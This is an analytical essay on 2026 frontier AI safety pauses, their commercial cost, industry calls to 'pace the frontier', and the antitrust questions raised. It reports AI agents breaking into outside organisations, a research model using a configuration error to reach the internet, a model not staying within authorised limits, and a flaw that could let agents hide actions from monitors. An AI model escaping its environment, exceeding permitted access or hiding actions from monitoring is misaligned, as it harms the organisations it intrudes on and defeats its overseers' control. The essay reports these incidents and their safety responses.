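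Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says more vaguely that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, contains no such clause, but it treats a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that test if a rival already sold a model that could do the same damage.

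The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. For example, if a careless developer's model already gives attackers 90% of the help that OpenAI's model could give, OpenAI's filters prevent only the remaining 10%, but OpenAI and its customers still bear the full burden of those filters.

But several developers can make this calculation at once. Each may find that relaxing its own filters adds little risk, but if they all do so, attackers will have more models to choose from and there will be no safe supplier at the frontier. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival helps, but it is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

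A clause like this could also discourage a rival from cutting safety, because OpenAI might do the same and remove the rival's advantage. But if OpenAI did cut safety in response, everyone would be less safe. The clause's wording may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### What developers gave up

The pauses of 2026 did not come from any of these clauses. Most of them followed trouble with the developer's own models.

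| Developer | What it gave up | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
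| Meta, by mid-September | The planned launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; a successor came out on 17 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

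Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. It is now a large part of how developers improve their models, so stopping it sets a developer back more than stopping a minor experiment would.

OpenAI's August pause slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers on 3 September. At the launch, OpenAI said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control, according to a Bulgarian news report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

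Anthropic described its own halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It is unclear whether these were the same interruption.

The two companies' pauses probably overlapped in part. If both paused for two weeks in August, neither fell behind the other in that time, and customers waiting for a better model could not get one from either. Each company would then have lost less than if it had paused alone, although neither had promised the other anything. Google DeepMind and others could still gain on both.

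Meta's delay is the least informative. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so a late model would hardly affect its sales. It may lose researchers or prestige, but a delay harms it far less than it harms a company that depends on selling access to models.

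### How OpenAI's September pause ended

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

OpenAI used the 11 days to attack its own systems. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said these flaws let agents move between systems and reach the live internet. It also said it found no easy route that agents could have used undetected by its monitors.

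Two outside evaluators that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI would have needed to repair these flaws even without rivals, because agents that escape can damage its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Much of the loss from this pause was therefore not a competitive penalty. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It might have lost more than 11 days of training if it had carried on without repairs.

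OpenAI lost a product as well as time when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, so customers who wanted OpenAI's best model waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

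Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which launched at a lower price, beat it on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. There is no sign that either company slowed down because OpenAI had. But Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 in September, so OpenAI was losing ground before GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

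### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

Mynavi News reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Zvi, who writes the thezvi blog, puts another new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 61. He says GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. He calls early comments from users "unpromising" but warns that it is too soon to judge.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Mynavi News notes that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model. OpenAI also cut its input and output prices by 20%, and Artificial Analysis found that the average task cost $4.00, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra.

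OpenAI therefore stayed at the frontier without clearly regaining the lead. A rough calculation suggests the September pause explains little of its three-point deficit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 75 days earlier. At that average pace, 11 days amount to about 0.7 of a point. The calculation would understate the loss if OpenAI also had to redo work on GPT-6.1 Astra.

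After the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters to go with the model.

OpenAI's revenue rose throughout these events, but reports disagree on by how much. The Business Times reported a run rate of over $40 billion on 13 August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion on 29 September. In October, a Reuters source said OpenAI had told investors that it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios may have mistaken the forecast for the current figure.

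Even the lower figure implies growth of 25% in about two months. The same source attributed the acceleration to GPT-6 Astra, which the August pause had delayed. Customers seem to have bought it readily once it arrived, which is consistent with the pause having postponed sales more than it lost them.

Investors' valuations don't show a penalty either. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and by November The Paypers put its target at $1.25 trillion. But prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares lowered their estimates even more, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November. The falling market explains both declines better than anything OpenAI withheld.

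### Almost three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June the American government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

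The order comes closest to an outside test of what a developer loses by being off the market, because Anthropic did not choose the date. A developer that delays a model voluntarily may pick a time when it expects to lose little. The order also named only Anthropic's models, so rivals could keep selling theirs.

The withdrawal did not obviously reduce Anthropic's revenue. Beforehand, the company had projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Augment Pulse. It took in $11.56 billion, 6% more, even though its newest models were unavailable for the last fifth of the quarter.

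The run rate shows a similar pattern. It was $47 billion in May and over $65 billion by the end of July, though the second figure comes from a single Reuters source. Annualised quarterly revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third. Straight-line growth between the midpoints of those quarters would have put the run rate at $64 billion at the end of July, so Anthropic was about on that path a month after Fable returned.

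But this test could easily miss a real loss. If Fable and Mythos would have raised revenue by 10%, going without them for 19 days cost about $0.24 billion, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic's forecast was wrong by nearly three times that amount. If revenue dipped in June but recovered by the end of July, the dip would not appear in the run-rate figures.

According to Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, few businesses had come to depend on Fable because it had been widely available for only three days when it was withdrawn. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for six months could do much more harm, because they would have to rebuild their products on another one.

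Some customers may have left later, adding to the third quarter's shortfall of about $1.5 billion against steady growth. Price cuts and discounts account for about $0.6 billion of that, according to figures in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The remaining $0.9 billion includes the effects of any customer losses in June, the data rule and stronger rivals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the cause of the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

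Scarce computing power may have limited the harm to Anthropic. Nolan reports that in the third quarter Anthropic was buying capacity on short contracts that cost it "significantly more" than its long ones, so it probably had few idle processors. If processors were also scarce in June, Anthropic could have used Fable's to serve customers with its older models.

Anthropic's standing suffered more visibly at first. Semafor observed that it is hard to sell shares in a company when one of its main products is off the market. Most of Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the White House, though, had strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. When access returned, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

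Anthropic told investors that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Investors still bought shares in its listing. The listing and the private sales planned alongside it totalled more than $107 billion, and the planned private buyers included Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

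A forced withdrawal is also imperfect evidence of how voluntary restraint affects a developer. Customers could blame the government and expect Anthropic to fight for the models' return, whereas a developer that holds back by choice might do so again. Anthropic lost time on the market, but it could keep developing new models during those weeks and so did not necessarily fall behind its competitors, which is the risk of pausing training.

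### Why the losses are so hard to see

Fast growth can hide lost revenue as well as lost customers. Suppose OpenAI's run rate rose from $40 billion to $50 billion between August and October, but its pauses had reduced its revenue by 5%. Without the pauses, its run rate would have reached about $52.6 billion. That would be growth of 32% instead of 25%, and either rate would look like success. The two reported figures for its run rate this autumn differ by $20 billion, nearly eight times the loss in this example.

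A training pause also takes months to affect revenue. Training that OpenAI lost in September could affect a model released in November, which businesses would test and adopt over the following months, so neither of the autumn run-rate figures could reflect any resulting loss. The first accounts that might include it cover the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, and by then further releases will have made it hard to isolate.

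Most pauses followed incidents, so they should be compared with what would have happened if the developer had carried on. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI faced a security problem and angry victims and politicians. Pausing may have been the cheapest response even for a company that cared only about profit. Such pauses therefore give little indication of what it would cost a developer to pause for the sake of outsiders before anything had gone wrong.

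All the pauses were short, too. OpenAI's two known training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of its training. A typical leader on Epoch's index stays ahead for seven weeks, about twice as long as the two pauses combined. The promise that Anthropic dropped could have required it to stop for months while its rivals trained several new models. Losses might then grow much faster than the length of the pause, as customers signed long contracts elsewhere and researchers left for companies that were still building. No leading developer paused for months in 2026, so Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise remains untested.

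Some companies that sell access to many developers' models through a single service may already have better data on short absences, because they can see which model each customer uses every day. Their records from June would show whether Fable's users moved to Anthropic's older models or to a rival, and whether they came back in July. If users moved to the older models, Anthropic would have lost little, but a lasting move to OpenAI or Google would be direct evidence of a competitive penalty.

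## Restraint agreed among rivals, and the charge that it is a cartel

If every developer holds back a model at the same time, customers have nowhere else to go, so no firm is penalised for waiting. The heads of several leading developers said in 2026 that they wanted to slow down together. Critics answered that competitors who agree to produce less have formed a cartel, whatever their motives.

### The call for a common pace

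In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories soon reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

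The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, a phrase that later appeared in a lawsuit against their employers.

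Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

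Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei claims that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, that the company will not slow the frontier alone.

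The claim about commercial advantage holds for a developer's position relative to its rivals, but not for its revenue. In the earlier example of a two-week delay, Anthropic would still forgo about $103 million if every developer waited.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei within a day, though they may not have meant the same thing. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding finished models would reduce misuse by customers but would not address Amodei's first worry, because a developer could still use the withheld models to build the next ones.

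In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

### How a slowdown could pay without making anyone safer

Developers can gain from a joint slowdown even if it has no effect on safety. In the earlier example, two developers matched each other's extra spending on faster releases. An agreement to stop that spending would raise each firm's profit from 8 to 10 a quarter, but their customers would wait longer for better models. So a developer's willingness to sign such an agreement is poor evidence that the agreement is about safety.

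Rivals have also used agreements to hold back safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A common safety standard for AI could also hold back safety if developers treated it as the most they should do.

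Smaller developers worry mainly that a freeze would keep them behind. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy", because the leaders already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, expects that firms shut out this way would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

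Amodei answers that pacing should bind only the best models. In a post that the newsletter The Code reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would leave developers free to catch up, which would hurt the leaders' business. He also pointed to SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

The two versions affect followers very differently. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and improves at the same speed. If both slow to half speed, the capability gap stays the same, and the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. If only the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after a year. Bellamy's objection is therefore sound against the first version but has little force against the second.

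But the second version brings back part of the competitive penalty, because only the leader has to give up an advantage. If the rule binds the follower once it draws level, the leader at least can't be overtaken. A leader might accept that, but would be less likely to accept a rule that the follower could ignore after catching up. Someone would also have to measure capabilities well enough to tell when the follower had caught up.

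Common rules can burden small firms even without a freeze. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the proposal for embedded evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts the evaluators itself and asks governments to impose them on competitors. If a team of evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a developer earning $200 million. An exemption like California's removes this burden for the smaller firm, but if a small firm can build a dangerous model cheaply, the exemption leaves that model unsupervised.

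Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objects to who decides, so his objection would apply even if slowing down were the right policy.

### Rivals in China

An agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. If Chinese developers keep their present speed, American developers can delay by no more than their lead in total without falling behind. A leader nine months ahead that slows to three-quarters speed loses three months of its lead each year, so after three years it has gained nine months for safety work and has no lead left. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore need a lead of at least that length, or cooperation from China.

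This overstates the problem if Chinese developers learn from American models, for example by training on their answers, because an American slowdown would then slow them too. Amodei also wants stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those controls might lengthen the lead.

However, the controls make an agreement harder to reach. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei would accept a deal with China only if it had "ironclad verifiability" or was so limited that cheating would not threaten the United States militarily. Nobody has yet built the means of verification that the employees asked for in July.

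### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, are usually illegal "per se", which means the court doesn't consider the firms' reasons.

A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains how the legal risk depends on the design of the pause, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as an example. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

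If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court may hold it illegal per se. In a middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output.

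To make a pause work, developers need a clear commitment, a duty to notify one another, inspection and a penalty for cheating. Work groups that restricted output relied on the same features. These features are also the best evidence that the developers made an agreement, so joint restraint is hardest to defend legally in the form most likely to last.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction.

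That last feature could also count against the developers. Courts applying the rule of reason look for benefits to competition, such as a better product. A joint project to make chatbots more accurate has such a benefit, but a pause that protects strangers from an attack has no obvious one. The law is therefore most favourable to cooperation on the kind of safety that buyers already reward, which is where developers least need an agreement.

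The legal risk also depends on an agreement's wording and purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. It guarantees that they are judged under the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, limits a successful private plaintiff's damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

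Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust lawsuits may deter developers even from testing jointly and sharing safety information. A developer could spend years in court even if it won.

### Why a government rule stands differently

A developer that stops because a statute requires it to has not conspired with anyone, so Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. A statute also binds firms that would never have signed an agreement, and a legislature can consider harm to outsiders, which a court applying the Sherman Act may not.

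Competitors may lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court held in 1961, in a dispute between railways and lorry companies, that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act even when it is meant to hurt a rival. The ruling would protect the employees' letter as a request to the American government.

Developers could not defend an agreed pause on the ground that it was meant to press Congress for a law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new cases until the city paid more for defending the poor. The lawyers were seeking legislation, and better pay might have helped their clients, but their refusal restrained trade before any law passed, so the Court held it illegal per se.

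Encouragement from officials doesn't give companies immunity either. Oil companies that propped up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that the government had known of their programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that only Congress could have given them immunity. On 4 September, three state lawmakers called on all frontier developers to "immediately establish" a mutually agreed pacing framework, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). A developer that complied could not rely on that request in court.

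Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is less than a law but more than encouragement. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies asked whether the waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Altman replied that developers need not wait for an exemption to start work, as the Los Angeles Times reports. He is right about embedded evaluators, which each company can invite separately, but not necessarily about a shared limit on computing power or release dates, which companies would have to agree on together.

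### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed, mostly in public and on a single day, to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

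The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, which they say replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control, and thinks that self-serving agreements among for-profit companies make this more likely.

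The claim looks weak on the facts reported so far. The chief executives agreed that the industry should slow down, but none is reported to have accepted a speed, date or limit. All the main developers kept releasing models that autumn. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, and even the effect of a pause on OpenAI's own revenue was hard to find.

The claim would be much stronger if the companies slowed down together. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had discussed it with one another. Courts also treat a firm's action as a sign of agreement when it would make no sense unless rivals did the same. The employees come close to saying that a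 slowdown would be such an action when they refer to pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

The rulings reported by mid-November concerned procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and to invoke arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

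By then developers also faced the opposite demand. On 12 November, nonprofit groups asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the groups won, all five companies would have to stop at the same time under a court order, which would give them a common rule without a private agreement.

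### Whether to stop without waiting for the others

Unilateral restraint avoids the antitrust problem, so the dispute in the autumn of 2026 was about whether it does any good. The writer Scott Alexander attacked a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters hold that a safety-minded developer must stop even if it expects its rivals to keep racing, that its employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi.

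Both men would prefer a global pause. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks one is unlikely. He expects that if AI turns out well, it will often be because careful people inside the leading companies made it safe during a race. If those people stop or quit, in his view, they may slightly raise the chance of a global pause but make the race more dangerous. Mowshowitz calls the need to prepare for a race Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that moderate forms of SURA would much hinder those preparations.

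Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and gives a 95% chance of a good outcome, while a race gives 70%. If stopping alone raises the chance of a pause to 15%, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that a race ends well by less than about 1.5 percentage points. If that chance is only 30% to begin with, the limit rises to 3.8 points. People who are pessimistic about making AI safe in a hurry therefore have more reason to stop alone. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. Mowshowitz is less sure, and sees several ways it could exceed 90%.

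One crux is whether rivals respond. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity, asked all developers to stop training their largest models for six months, and Felstead observes that none did. Nor did rivals visibly slow when OpenAI paused in September 2026. But OpenAI immediately matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators. Amodei says in his November essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. Amodei heads Anthropic and his account flatters it, though it fits the other evidence. Rivals copy precautions that are inexpensive, and a long pause is expensive.

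They also disagree about what a careful developer loses by falling behind. Anthropic has argued that a unilateral pause would only change who is in front. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this weakens Amodei's case, because first place then adds less influence, and racing for it encourages others to race. A lead could also give a careful developer time for safety work just before the most dangerous models arrive. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks it wild to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a careful developer gives up much less by losing its lead than Alexander supposes.

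A developer could limit its loss by pausing for a fixed period and restarting if its rivals carry on. Anthropic has said only that it would expect to slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so too. If every developer makes that offer, none will pause first. A fixed-period pause can begin before rivals agree to stop, though by the earlier estimate a four-week delay could cost Anthropic about $0.52 billion.

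A developer that pauses can't easily tell whether its rivals have paused too. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will pause, and a 50% chance that an unpaused rival will release nothing in any given month. After one month without a release, the chance that the rival has paused is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. After three months it is 77%, but by then the developer has been paused for nearly twice as long as a typical leader stays in front. If the rival has taken Musk's course and stopped releasing models without slowing its research, the lack of releases doesn't show that it has paused.

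Evaluators inside both companies could answer the question in days. But a conditional pause is harder to defend in court than an unconditional one. If a developer announces that it will restart unless its rivals stop, it invites them to act together, and under *Interstate Circuit*, a rival that accepts by stopping might be part of an agreement.

### Testing the rules that exist

A common rule can remove the competitive penalty only if someone can detect and punish breaches, and if the rule covers the firms that would otherwise take the customers. The arrangements in force in late 2026 meet these conditions unevenly.

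| Arrangement | Who could see a breach | Consequence for the developer | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor | None in law | Developers that didn't sign |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | Damage to its reputation | Developers that don't invite them |
| California's SB 53 | The state, from published safety plans and incident reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Most smaller developers |
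| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or withdrawal of the model | Models not on the European market |

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most.

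Illinois has chosen audits, but evaluators with daily access can see much more than an auditor who visits occasionally. If an auditor came once a year, a developer could train and release several models between visits, given how often the lead changes. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may also be lenient, like New York's garages. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly accuses the evaluators Amodei favours of having ties to Anthropic.

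Fines need to be large to matter. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $1 million is about eight minutes' sales. The European maximum of 3% is about 11 days' sales, which is what a developer would lose by withholding for 110 days a model that adds 10% to its revenue. A developer that cared only about profit might pay the fine to avoid a longer delay. The maximum is based on the previous year's revenue, so if sales have since quadrupled, the fine equals the loss from only a 27-day delay. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is a much stronger threat, since it would take away the sales the developer broke the rule to get.

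European rules also reach furthest. They apply to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it is based. A Chinese or American developer could avoid them only by not selling there, and then it would take no European customers from developers that complied.

None of these arrangements limits the speed of development. They can put developers on an equal footing in testing, security and reporting, but a developer that takes an extra month to deal with a worrying result still falls a month behind its rivals. The European rules apply mainly to models on the market. They largely exclude a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, even if that model is doing most of the work of developing the next one. Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to cover this case, but Congress has not enacted them.
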